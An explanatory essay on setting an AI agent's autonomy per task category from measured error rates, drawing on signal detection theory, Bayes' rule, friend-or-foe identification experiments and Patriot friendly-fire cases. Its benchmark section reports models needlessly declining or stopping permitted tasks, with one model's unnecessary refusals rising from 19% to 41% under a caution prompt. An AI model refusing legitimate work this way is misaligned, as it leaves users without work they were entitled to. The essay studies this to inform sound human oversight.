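# Granting AI Autonomy by Task Category According to Measured Error Rates

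## What it means to grant autonomy by task category

Granting autonomy by task category is a way to decide what an AI system may do without a person's approval. The operator sorts the system's work into categories, measures how often the system makes errors in each, and gives each category its own permission.

Suppose a shop runs one AI agent, a program in which a language model can operate other software as well as write text. The agent answers customers' questions about their orders, issues refunds, and deletes accounts on request. In a month it handles 9,000 order questions and gets 180 wrong (2%), 900 refund requests and gets 63 wrong (7%), and 100 deletions and gets 20 wrong (20%). Over all 10,000 requests the agent is right 97.4% of the time, but that figure mostly reflects order questions, which make up 90% of the requests. These numbers are invented, but any overall accuracy rate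 is weighted by task volume in the same way. An owner who saw only the 97.4% might let the agent delete accounts on its own, even though it gets one in five deletions wrong.

Real agents are uneven in this way too. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks such as booking travel and managing files. The two tasks in a pair were nearly identical, except that the agent should carry out one and should decline or query the other. A model scored only if it got both right. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 59.5% across eight kinds of situation. It managed 97% where the trouble was a missing tool and 33% where the instruction was ambiguous. Each situation had only 30 to 39 pairs, so the single figures are rough, and newer models have appeared since. A gap of more than 60 points inside one model is still far too wide for its average to guide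 anyone. (The categories there are reasons to stop, which is a different way of cutting up the work from "refunds" and "deletions".)

### The rule in outline

Before the agent starts work, the operator defines the task categories, tests the agent in each category on cases with known correct answers, and sets a maximum acceptable error rate for each.

1. The system assigns each incoming task to a category.
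2. It looks up the error rate measured for that category.
3. It compares the rate with the category's threshold. Thresholds differ because mistakes differ in cost: a wrong deletion and a wrong delivery date need not share one.
4. If the rate is below the threshold, the agent acts. If it is above, the agent either prepares the action and asks a person to approve it, or refuses and hands over the whole task.
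5. The operator keeps measuring. Someone checks a random share of the unreviewed decisions afterwards (an audit sample), and the permission goes up or down with the new estimate.

Given the invented figures, the shop might let the agent answer order questions alone, require approval for refunds, and leave deletions to its staff. The operator doesn't need to repeat the second and third steps for every customer, because it can work out the permissions in advance and store them in a table.

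Each step is more complicated than it looks. For example, a customer who writes "the parcel never came, so send my money back and close my account" has made a request that belongs to all three categories, and the agent has to handle it somehow. The fifth step is the easiest to neglect because nothing visibly breaks when people stop doing it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends re-running an agent's tests at regular intervals, because reliability can degrade without anyone noticing as conditions change from those of the original test.

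### Permission as a scale

An autonomy permission is what a system may do in a task category without prior human approval. Permissions range from only giving advice to acting without review, with more levels than the coarse division into "act, ask or refuse."

The best-known scale of this sort comes from undersea robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control underwater vehicles and manipulator arms from a distance, and described ten levels of sharing a job between a person and a computer. At the first level the person makes every decision. At the fifth the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the sixth it announces the action and leaves the person time to stop it, and at the seventh it acts and then reports. At the tenth the computer decides, acts, and also settles whether anyone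 hears about it. Applied to a refund, and with some levels merged, the scale looks like this:

| Permission | What the agent does with a refund request | Level in Sheridan and Verplank (roughly) |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Lists the options or recommends one; a clerk decides and pays | 2–4 |
| Act on approval | Prepares the payment and waits for a clerk to say yes | 5 |
| Act unless stopped | Announces the payment, waits a fixed time, then pays | 6 |
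| Act and report | Pays, then tells a clerk | 7 |
| Act unreviewed | Pays; a clerk finds out only by asking or through an audit sample | 8–10 |

The biggest jump is between the second row, "act on approval," and the third, "act unless stopped." If the clerk is away, money moves only under the third.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, sorts more recent scales for AI agents by whether they grade the agent's task performance, the agent's role, or the user's role. The scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), grades the user's role, which goes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. Their main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, and can let a weaker one run alone on a simple,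 well-defined job. Under permission by category, autonomy is still a separate decision, but measured performance should govern it.

Task complexity would be a poor basis for deciding what an agent is permitted to do. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy level as the highest task complexity at which it still succeeds more often than a target rate, where complexity means the number and organisation of the skills and steps in the task. This is a reasonable measure of capability, but deleting an account can take one step, so granting permissions in order of complexity would make deletion one of the first tasks handed over.

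### Choosing function by function

The idea of fitting the level of automation to the job is older than language models, and aviation produced an early version of the whole rule. In the late 1980s McDaniel, in *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation*, written at a US Air Force laboratory, set out ten levels of automation for the functions of a fighter aircraft, much like the ones above. At one level the system waits indefinitely for the pilot's consent, and at the next it waits a fixed time and then goes ahead. McDaniel wanted each function's level to depend mainly on how reliably the automation performs it and how critical it is to survival and the mission. Designers should assume that a new or unproven subsystem is less reliable than predicted. Any authority a pilot delegated to a machine was conditional on the machine continuing to perform acceptably, which is a version of the fifth step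 of the rule.

McDaniel wrote that nobody had yet gathered the data to determine which level of automation is permissible at a given reliability, and advised leaving a function to the pilot rather than automating it badly.

It also contains an exception that any version of the rule has to account for. However well the system performed, the decision to fire weapons could not be fully automated, and the pilot had to give informed consent. McDaniel's reason concerned authority and responsibility, which a low error rate does not resolve. An operator can reasonably set a similar limit on autonomy in some categories. A shop might require a person to confirm every account deletion, even if the agent's error rate there falls to almost nothing. Such a limit is compatible with the measured rule.

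The standard general framework is *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides a system's work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and each of these four functions can have its own level of automation. An agent handling a refund might fetch the order record and compare it with the returns policy unsupervised, then recommend a decision and leave the payment to a clerk. A designer first considers how a proposed level would affect the workload, situational awareness and skills of the people involved, and their readiness to catch mistakes, then judges the level by the automation's reliability and the harm its outcomes could cause.

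So the model ranks human effects above the error rate, and a rule based on measured error rates can easily lose that order. The model takes both reliability and cost into account, but it has no formula for how many errors of which kind are too many. To set those limits, the operator needs a more exact description of an error than "wrong".

### The four outcomes

For each refund request, the agent decides whether the refund is due. It can be right or wrong whether it approves or denies the request. Suppose the shop tests the agent on 1,000 past requests for which the shop already knows the correct answer.

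| | Agent pays ("yes") | Agent declines ("no") | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund is due | 744 hits | 56 misses | 800 |
| Refund is not due | 14 false alarms | 186 correct rejections | 200 |

The base rate is the share of cases that belong to each true class. Here, 80% of the requests are for refunds that are due. The error rate by true class is the share of cases in a class that the agent gets wrong. The agent gets 56 of 800 due refunds and 14 of 200 undue ones wrong, so both rates are 7% here, but they can differ. The predictive value is the probability that a particular "yes" or "no" from the agent is right, and it depends on the base rate as well as the error rates.

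For the shop, a miss angers a customer and a false alarm loses money. Combat identification, the military task of telling friendly, enemy and neutral forces apart before deciding whether to fire, has the same four outcomes, but the consequences are much worse. A false alarm can mean firing on one's own side, and a miss can leave an enemy free to attack. Armed forces have long experience of decisions in which both kinds of error can kill, so their studies are useful to anyone deciding when a machine's answer is good enough to act on.

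### Sensitivity and criterion

Engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the 1950s from work on radar and perception. It explains the four outcomes with two quantities, sensitivity and the criterion. The theory assumes that every case gives the decision maker some amount of evidence for "yes". Refunds that are due tend to give more evidence than refunds that are not, but the two groups overlap, like a pair of bell curves. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their spread. The criterion is the strength of evidence at which the decision maker switches from no to yes.

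Sensitivity follows from two rates that the table already contains:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% gives 0. The agent's hit rate of 93% gives about 1.476 and its false-alarm rate of 7% gives about −1.476, so d′ = 1.476 − (−1.476), or about 2.95. A decision maker that paid due and undue refunds at the same rate would have a d′ of zero.

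The usual measure of the criterion is c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. For this agent, c is zero, so it has no bias either way. Both formulas assume that the two curves have the same spread, which may not be true of real data.

If the shop tells the agent to be stricter about paying, and c rises to 0.5 while d′ stays at 2.95, the hit rate falls to about 84% and the false-alarm rate to about 2.4%. On the same 1,000 requests, the agent now pays about 5 undue refunds instead of 14, and refuses about 132 valid claims instead of 56. Its accuracy drops from 93% to 86%, although it tells valid and invalid requests apart as well as before. Whether the stricter setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

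Language models show the same split between how well they distinguish cases and which answer they favor. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, report how two small open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, did on a test of whether to call a software tool. Their balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracy on each true class) were 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Someone choosing between them by balanced accuracy alone would miss this difference.

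Larger models differ in the same way. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly equal sensitivity, 1.78 and 1.73, with criteria of 0.47 and 0.01. These work out to GPT-5.5 stopping on about 66% of the tasks where it should have stopped, and needlessly on about 9% of the rest. For Opus 4.7 the figures are about 80% and 19%. (Here "yes" means stopping, so a positive c is a leaning towards action. Dong and colleagues treat acting as the "yes", and a positive c in their results means the reverse. A criterion is unreadable until one knows which answer counts as yes.)

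A model's tendency to decline tasks is also easy to shift. When Liu and colleagues added a paragraph of instructions urging caution, the share of tasks Opus 4.7 declined but should have done rose from 19% to 41%, while its sensitivity was almost unchanged. The same paragraph improved sensitivity in two other models, though the researchers wrote it knowing the kinds of trap in the test. A measured error rate therefore applies only to the model with the instructions used in the test, and an organization that rewrites the prompt has to measure again.

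A model's leaning toward or against acting also doesn't reliably carry over from one kind of task to another. Dong and colleagues tested whether models could judge when a physical tool would help, such as a humidifier in a damp room, and compared the results with four existing benchmarks on when to act. A model's sensitivity on their test correlated with its sensitivity on three of the four, but its criterion, which measures its leaning, did not consistently predict its criterion on the other benchmarks. The study used open models of at most 70 billion parameters, mostly with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the leading systems of late 2026 may be more consistent. Until someone shows that they are, a shop that finds its agent cautious about refunds has learned very little about how it will handle deletions.

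## Why each answer a system gives needs its own error rate

Sorting work into categories avoids a misleading average across tasks, but the average error rate within a category can also mislead. A system that decides between two possibilities may be far more reliable when it gives one answer than when it gives the other. For example, the two answers from an identification friend or foe (IFF) system rest on different kinds of evidence. The system sends a coded query to a target and listens for a coded reply that only friendly equipment should be able to give.

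The technique was first used in aircraft, and the US Army worked on a version for tanks after the 1991 Gulf War. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993), part of a study for the US Congress, attributed 35 of the 148 American combat deaths in that war (24%) to friendly fire.

### Query and reply

The Army's version was the Battlefield Combat Identification System (BCIS). FAS's *Battlefield Combat Identification System (BCIS)*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how it worked, as do Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*:

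1. The gunner aims at a vehicle and uses the laser rangefinder to measure its distance. This triggers the query automatically.
2. An antenna aligned with the gunner's sight sends an encrypted radio message towards the target.
3. If the target carries a working BCIS transponder (a radio that answers when it receives the right signal), the transponder broadcasts an encrypted reply in all directions.
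4. If the shooter's equipment receives a valid reply, a "friend" light comes on in the gunner's sight and a voice confirms it.
5. If it receives no reply, or an invalid one, the gunner gets the answer "unknown".

The exchange took less than a second and worked between ground vehicles 150 metres to 5.5 kilometres apart. BCIS only advised the gunner, who still decided whether to fire. The Pentagon scrapped it in 2001, according to Defense Update's *Battlefield Identification System (BCIS)* (2004). Any system that can recognise only its own side gives the same pair of answers, because it has to label everyone else some version of "unknown".

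### What "unknown" leaves open

For "friend" to appear, the target must have a powered transponder with the right code, and the signals must get through in both directions. All of that is unlikely to happen by accident, so a false "friend" would mainly come from an enemy faking the reply, which Bryant and Smith call a potential problem for IFF. Encryption and frequent security key changes make the reply harder to fake.

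The gunner gets "unknown" when the system receives no reply. The target may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend who has no transponder, whose transponder is broken or out of power, or who is behind a hill. Dust and humidity can also disrupt the signals.

Good hardware doesn't solve this problem. Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, cites an estimate that a similar device for foot soldiers is nearly 99% reliable, but notes that reliability in operations is often much lower. The 99% applies to equipment that is present and powered. An allied soldier who was never issued the device still comes up as "unknown", however well everyone else's works.

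Friendly forces without transponders would not have been rare. According to GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* (2001), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the Army initially planned to buy 1,520 sets, too few for a larger operation. Allied vehicles might also lack compatible transponders. In 1991 two American A-10 aircraft destroyed two British armoured vehicles and killed nine soldiers. *Representing the Human Decision Maker in Combat Identification* (Dean and Handley, 2006) attributes the incident partly to the pilots' limited training in recognising British vehicles. A query system on the aircraft would have helped only if the British vehicles had carried compatible transponders.

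In FAS's description, a gunner who receives an "unknown" continues with the usual procedures for engaging a target, which is roughly where the gunner stood before sending the query. Those procedures include rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may fire. *Avoiding Fratricide* explains that such rules treat ambiguous targets either as friendly until proven hostile or as hostile until proven friendly. The same "unknown" can therefore lead the gunner to fire under one set of rules and wait under another. Waiting has drawbacks too, and Dean and Handley list delay among the results of poor identification because a force may have to stop or go around while it works out who is in front of it.

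### An aid whose two answers are both reliable

Bryant and Smith tested how much IFF helps the person holding the weapon. Their 24 volunteers were laboratory employees, students and people recruited from local universities. Each guarded a checkpoint in a modified version of the computer game *Unreal Tournament 2004*. Simulated soldiers walked into view one at a time, and the volunteer had to shoot enemies and spare friends, telling them apart by their weapon, uniform, way of walking and whether they were aiming their rifle.

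Each volunteer did this under three conditions: with no aid, with an IFF box on the rifle, and with a hand-held map that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots. The light on the rifle box turned blue for a friend and stayed dark for anyone else.

Both aids raised the hit rate (the share of enemies shot) and lowered the false-alarm rate (the share of friends shot). The report gives the rates only in charts, but its significance tests imply that the hit rate rose by roughly 10 percentage points and the false-alarm rate fell by roughly 8. Sensitivity (d′) also rose. The difference between the rifle light and the map was not statistically significant on any of the three measures.

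The two aids did differ in bias. Without an aid the volunteers leaned towards holding fire, with the rifle light they had almost no leaning, and with the map they leaned towards shooting. (The report's printed formula for bias contradicts its explanation of the sign. The directions here follow the explanation, which is the only one that fits the second experiment, where more friends were shot and the hit rate hardly changed.)

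This is the least secure of the findings. The leaning towards shooting didn't reappear when a second group used the same up-to-date map. The instructions also pushed volunteers to fire by telling them that the enemy was on its way to attack an orphanage. The experimenters included this because people in pilot studies had been too cautious for the study's purposes. A few sentences can move the criterion, as they did when Liu and colleagues gave language models a cautionary paragraph.

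An earlier experiment on the same simulator shows that the two error rates can change independently. Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, made the appearance or behaviour of friends and enemies less predictable. The hit rate changed, but the false-alarm rate and sensitivity did not change significantly, so someone monitoring only friendly fire would have missed the effect. Volunteers seemed to demand much stronger evidence before shooting when friends looked unfamiliar, and slightly weaker evidence when enemies did.

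Bryant and Smith acknowledge that their simulator has crude graphics and leaves out weather, stress and most of what makes the real task hard. It also had no civilians at the checkpoint, and every friend's transponder worked, which matters more for deciding permissions. An unlit light therefore always meant an enemy, so the volunteers could trust it as much as a blue one. The experiment measured how much IFF helps when both of its answers are right.

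### An aid with one unreliable answer

Kogler's experiment used a system whose "unknown" answers were deliberately unreliable and whose "friend" answers were always correct. Twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition at pop-up silhouettes 75 to 200 metres away. In each run they saw ten threats in tiger-stripe camouflage and five friends in standard US Army camouflage. Each silhouette stayed up for three or four seconds or until hit. The soldiers were ordered to shoot every threat on sight and to minimize fire on friends and non-combatants.

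The soldiers did some runs without an aid. In the others, they could press a switch on the rifle and hear either "friend-friend-friend" or "unknown" in a headset. One version of the aid recognised all five friends. The other, which Kogler calls 60% reliable, recognised three and answered "unknown" for the other two. Both versions answered "unknown" for all ten threats. The soldiers knew before each run which version they had. They wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% (close to dusk) of the light.

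Adding up Kogler's counts for the individual soldiers gives the number of friends they shot at:

| Light through the goggles | No aid | Aid that recognised 3 of 5 friends | Aid that recognised all 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 of 60 (33%) | 9 of 60 (15%) | 0 of 60 |
| 10% | 22 of 60 (37%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 0 of 60 |
| 2% | 41 of 60 (68%) | 17 of 60 (28%) | 0 of 60 |
| All runs | 83 of 180 (46%) | 38 of 180 (21%) | 0 of 180 |

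The weaker aid more than halved friendly fire, even though it failed to recognise two friends in every run. This doesn't show that its "unknown" answers did any good. Across the 36 runs with that aid, soldiers heard a false "unknown" for up to 72 friends. No soldier shot at more than two friends in a run, as we would expect if soldiers spared everyone announced as a friend and fired only at some of the others. This is an inference, because Kogler's counts don't show which friends came under fire, but the other aid's perfect record supports it.

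If the inference is right, soldiers shot at 38 of 72 friends whom the aid labelled "unknown" (53%), compared with 46% of friends when soldiers had no aid. In the darkest goggles, the rates were 71% and 68%. The whole benefit therefore came from the "friend" answer, since friends whom the aid failed to recognise were no safer than with no aid and may have been in slightly more danger.

The aid did not measurably increase missed threats. Soldiers failed to engage about one in ten, with no significant difference between conditions. The aid did not slow them down either. Their first shot at a threat came after 3.3 seconds on average with an aid and 3.4 without, although the query took 1.9 seconds. Kogler thinks the answer made the rest of the decision quicker.

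Live ammunition makes this a more serious test than a computer game, but it had only twelve participants, all military police rather than infantry. The difference between the weaker aid and no aid was statistically significant only when participants wore the darkest goggles. The silhouettes did not shoot back, and none represented civilians. The experiment is good evidence that soldiers use a reliable "friend" signal, but it can't be used to predict the rate of friendly fire in a war.

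### False marks and missing marks

In Kogler's study, the system was unreliable when it stayed silent. *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) compared that kind of failure with the opposite kind, in which the system's alerts are unreliable. Its 140 participants, 83 undergraduates and 57 online workers, looked for tanks in computer-generated pictures of grassland and clicked on each one they found. An aid placed an icon above objects it identified as tanks, imitating an augmented-reality display, which lays digital marks over what a soldier sees.

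One group had an aid that missed some tanks but never marked anything else. The other group had an aid that marked every tank but also gave false alarms by marking some houses. In both groups, the researchers varied the aid's reliability from 25% to 100% and compared each person's results with and without the aid.

So at any reliability below 100%, each aid had one answer that was always right and one that was sometimes wrong. The percentage alone doesn't reveal which. The damage was very different:

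- With the aid that missed tanks, people never did worse at finding them than they did alone, even at the lowest reliability. They searched for longer and made up for what the aid left out.
- With the aid that marked houses, even a fairly small amount of error made people miss more tanks than they missed with no aid at all. They also clicked on more houses. As the false marks multiplied, they spent less time on each picture, and the researchers suspect that many simply gave up.

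Overall, people with the second aid were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people with the first, and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank. The false marks did more harm at greater distances, presumably because distant objects are harder to check.

The two groups had different tasks even when the reliability percentages matched. The researchers counted 36 "targets" at each level of reliability, but in the second group these included the marked houses. At 25% reliability, the first group was therefore looking for 36 tanks, 9 of them marked, while the second was looking for 9 tanks among 36 marks. Some of the difference in results may come from the second group having fewer tanks to find. The scenes were also simple, with no tank hidden behind a tree, and Monfort and colleagues say that the result might reverse in a harder search. They cite earlier experiments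 in which false alarms and misses did about equal harm. Soldiers whose lives depended on the search would probably also try harder than students earning course credit, at least for a while.

How much harm an unreliable answer does depends on what happens next, so a missing signal is not always the safer failure. Someone looking for tanks can treat an unmarked patch of grass as a patch still to be searched. But Kogler's soldiers had a few seconds to act and orders to shoot threats on sight, so an "unknown" could lead them to shoot.

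### One permission for each answer

When a system is about to act, nobody yet knows the case's true class. A gunner who knew that the target was a friend would not need a query. The gunner does have the system's answer, so permission to act has to depend on that answer. Under the rule from the previous section, the operator should look up how often this particular answer is wrong, then judge whether that error rate is low enough for the action that follows from it.

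Kogler's weaker aid shows how much a single accuracy figure can leave out. If "unknown" counts as correct when the target was a threat, the aid was right about 13 of the 15 targets in a run, or 87%. A hypothetical second aid that recognised all five friends but also announced two of the ten threats as friends would have the same accuracy.

| | Kogler's weaker aid | Imaginary second aid |
|---|---|---|
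| Overall accuracy | 13 of 15 (87%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Targets called "friend" that were friends | 3 of 3 | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Targets called "unknown" that were threats | 10 of 12 (83%) | 8 of 8 |

These two aids should get opposite permissions. Based on the firing-range results, an army might let a "friend" answer from the first one block the trigger automatically, at least until an enemy learned to fake the reply. An "unknown" from the same aid would have to leave the decision with the soldier. If the second one could block the trigger, it would stop soldiers from firing on two enemies in every run, although its "unknown" would be dependable on that range.

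The "60%" on Kogler's aid is the share of friends that the aid recognised. It is no better than the 87% as a guide to whether a given answer is right, and someone who used it that way would underrate both answers. Before using a reliability figure to set a permission, an operator needs to find out which count the tester divided by which.

The same check changes what the shop should do with its refund agent. In the test of 1,000 requests, the agent got 93% right. It paid 758 requests, 744 of them correctly (98%), and declined 242, only 186 of them correctly (77%). If the shop required 95% accuracy before letting the agent act alone and looked only at the overall 93%, it would hold back every decision. If it looked at the two answers separately, it could let the agent pay without approval and send the refusals to a clerk. The clerk would then see about a quarter of the requests, including all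 56 that the agent wrongly declined.

"Refund" has in effect become two categories, paying and declining. If both answers comfortably meet the standard, the operator doesn't need to split them. If one doesn't, it may help to split that answer further. BCIS gave the gunner the same "unknown" for an invalid reply as for no reply, though an invalid reply means that something is transmitting. Similarly, a refund agent might decline one request because the tracking record shows that the parcel was delivered, and another because it couldn't find the record. The second kind of refusal resembles an unanswered query, and the shop could measure it separately and send those cases to a clerk even if it trusted the first kind.

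Measuring a separate error rate for each answer requires enough test cases that produce that answer. The shop's 1,000 requests produced 758 payments but only 242 refusals, and fewer still for each reason. Each answer's error rate also depends on the mix of cases in the test. The agent was equally accurate on due and undue refunds, and its refusals were less reliable than its payments only because due refunds outnumbered undue ones four to one.

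## How base rates change what an error rate means

If refunds had been due on only half of the shop's 1,000 requests, instead of 80%, the agent would have made 500 payments and 500 refusals, and 93% of each would have been correct. The share of its refusals that were correct would have risen from 77% to 93% without any change in the agent.

### From error rates to predictive value

Suppose the shop gives its agent another job, which is to watch logins and freeze any account that a thief seems to be using. In tests the agent freezes the account in 99% of logins by thieves (hits) and 1% of logins by genuine customers (false alarms). Over 100,000 logins, the results depend heavily on how many of them are by thieves:

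| Logins by thieves | Thieves frozen out | Customers frozen out | Share of freezes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (one in two) | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 1,000 (one in 100) | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 100 (one in 1,000) | 99 | 999 | 9% |

The agent handles 99% of logins correctly in every row, but in the last row about ten out of eleven freezes affect a genuine customer.

The same calculation works for any detector. Call the base rate b, the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f. A "yes" can come about in two ways. Either the case is positive and the detector catches it, which happens in a share b × h of all cases, or the case is negative and the detector gets it wrong, which happens in a share (1 − b) × f. The predictive value of a "yes" is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

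predictive value = (b × h) ÷ [(b × h) + (1 − b) × f]

This is Bayes' rule, which takes its name from Thomas Bayes, an 18th-century English minister. It is easier to use with odds:

odds that a "yes" is right = odds before the answer × (h ÷ f)

For the login agent, h ÷ f is 99, so a "yes" always multiplies the odds that the login is by a thief by 99. If half the logins are by thieves, the odds go from 1:1 to 99:1. If one in a thousand logins is by a thief, they go from 1:999 to 99:999, or roughly 1:10. For 99% of freezes to be correct at that base rate, the shop would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.001%.

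The same imbalance makes the agent's decision to leave an account alone more reliable. When one login in a thousand is by a thief, that decision is wrong about once in 99,000 times. The shop can let the agent make it without review, but shouldn't let the agent freeze accounts without a check unless a wrongful freeze does very little harm.

Many tests fix the base rate by design. In the paired tasks that Liu and colleagues gave to language models, exactly half called for the agent to stop. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped on about 80% of those and on 19% of the rest. About 81% of its stops were therefore justified, and about 20% of the tasks it went ahead with were ones it should have declined. Now suppose that only one in twenty tasks in an office calls for a stop (an invented figure). If the model stopped at the same rates on each kind of task, which it may not do outside the test, it would be more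 annoying to use than the test suggests, but also safer. Only 18% of its stops would be justified, but only about 1% of the tasks it went ahead with would be ones it should have declined.

### What a missing reply means

The same arithmetic applies when an identification friend or foe (IFF) system returns "unknown". Suppose 10% of friends fail to reply to a query and no enemy ever replies.

If half of 1,000 contacts are friends, 50 friends and 500 enemies stay silent, so an "unknown" is a friend 9% of the time. If nine in ten are friends, 90 friends and 100 enemies stay silent, and an "unknown" is a friend 47% of the time. If 99 in 100 are friends, the figure is 91%, so a gunner who took silence as a sign of an enemy would usually be wrong. The equipment works equally well in all three cases, and a "friend" answer is always right because by assumption only friends can produce one.

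This makes "unknown" least informative for the side that dominates the battlefield, since most of what its troops see is friendly. Soldiers can also learn the wrong lesson from an exercise if its mix of friends and threats differs from what they will meet in combat. Kogler's soldiers met two threats for every friend, and when the weaker aid responded "unknown", the target was a friend 17% of the time. With two friends for every threat, it would have been a friend 44% of the time.

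### Patriot's automatic mode

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system had to classify a far more lopsided mix of hostile and non-hostile objects. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them, and its launchers fire interceptor missiles at those classified as hostile.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the Patriot system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. These are the "act on approval" and "act unless stopped" permissions from the scale for refunds. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

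Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thought the mode was reasonable there because Safeguard would have been fighting the opening salvo of a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and misidentification is much more likely. It therefore used the same decision logic under a different base rate, although Hawley describes the problem more broadly as software too brittle for ambiguous situations.

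When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to engage ballistic missiles too quickly for a person to take part in each step. Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft in that war, though there were anecdotal reports of close calls, and the Army became confident in automatic operation. Hawley described its dangers in a 1992 working paper, but his warning had no effect.

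### Two friendly aircraft

In 2003 Patriot's job was to defend against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in the early hours of 23 March, local time, as it descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The battery's display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

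Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, writes that the battery needed human approval for each launch and that the operator accepted the computer's classification, so the engagement was not automatic. The British account calls the battery "autonomous" in the sense that it was working without its own communications links to headquarters.

Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before any shot. The batteries could stay in automatic mode because they couldn't fire until a launcher returned to ready status.

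On 2 April, near Karbala in Iraq, Patriot displays showed an incoming ballistic missile. In Hawley's account, the officer directing the battalion's fire gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The officer either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. So the engagement was automatic, although the officer unintentionally triggered it.

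Accounts differ on what the radars had picked up. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. On this account there was no missile, and the interceptor, which steers itself in its last moments with its own seeker, found the F/A-18 instead. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, concluded that the radars had picked up the F/A-18 and the system had misclassified it. So did the official investigation, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The disagreement may be impossible to settle because none of the battalion's data recorders had been working, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television report by a journalist who had been embedded with the battalion.

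The investigation also found that two batteries and the command centre all identified the track as a missile, and that each one's report made the others more confident. How much confidence the agreement justified depends on how independent the reports were. If the detector with 99% hits and 1% false alarms is used where one case in a thousand is positive, a single "yes" is right 9% of the time. If a second detector with the same error rates makes its mistakes independently, two "yes" answers are right 91% of the time. If it makes the same mistakes as the first, the figure stays at 9%. Patriot units with similar radars and software, watching the same aircraft, could easily share a mistake.

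### What else went wrong

The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew didn't know about. US Central Command blamed the misidentification on this fault, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the engagement, but listed seven other contributory factors. One was that the battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted type had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

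Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were another factor. They were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. In signal detection terms, the criterion was too lenient for a place where real anti-radiation missiles were rare.

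Training made the crews less likely to catch such a mistake. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study of how the Army had handled the human side of the system, describes a culture of "trusting the system without question". Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but operator training didn't include this information. Crews practised set drills, and the Army often gave key positions to inexperienced people. The crew that fired on the Tornado had learned to recognise generic threats but had little practice at spotting false alarms.

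Poor data links also kept useful information from the batteries. The battery that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment from the United States, and reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio. CNA reports that, in the second case, an E-3 early-warning aircraft was tracking the F/A-18 as friendly but Patriot didn't match that track to its own. Planners also had not set up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

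Each of these faults made it more likely that Patriot would mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, or that nobody would notice in time. The base rate caused none of them, and a working transponder would have saved the Tornado however many aircraft were in the sky. But the number of friendly flights determined how often the faults could do harm, and because Iraq fired few missiles, there were few correct engagements to weigh against the mistakes.

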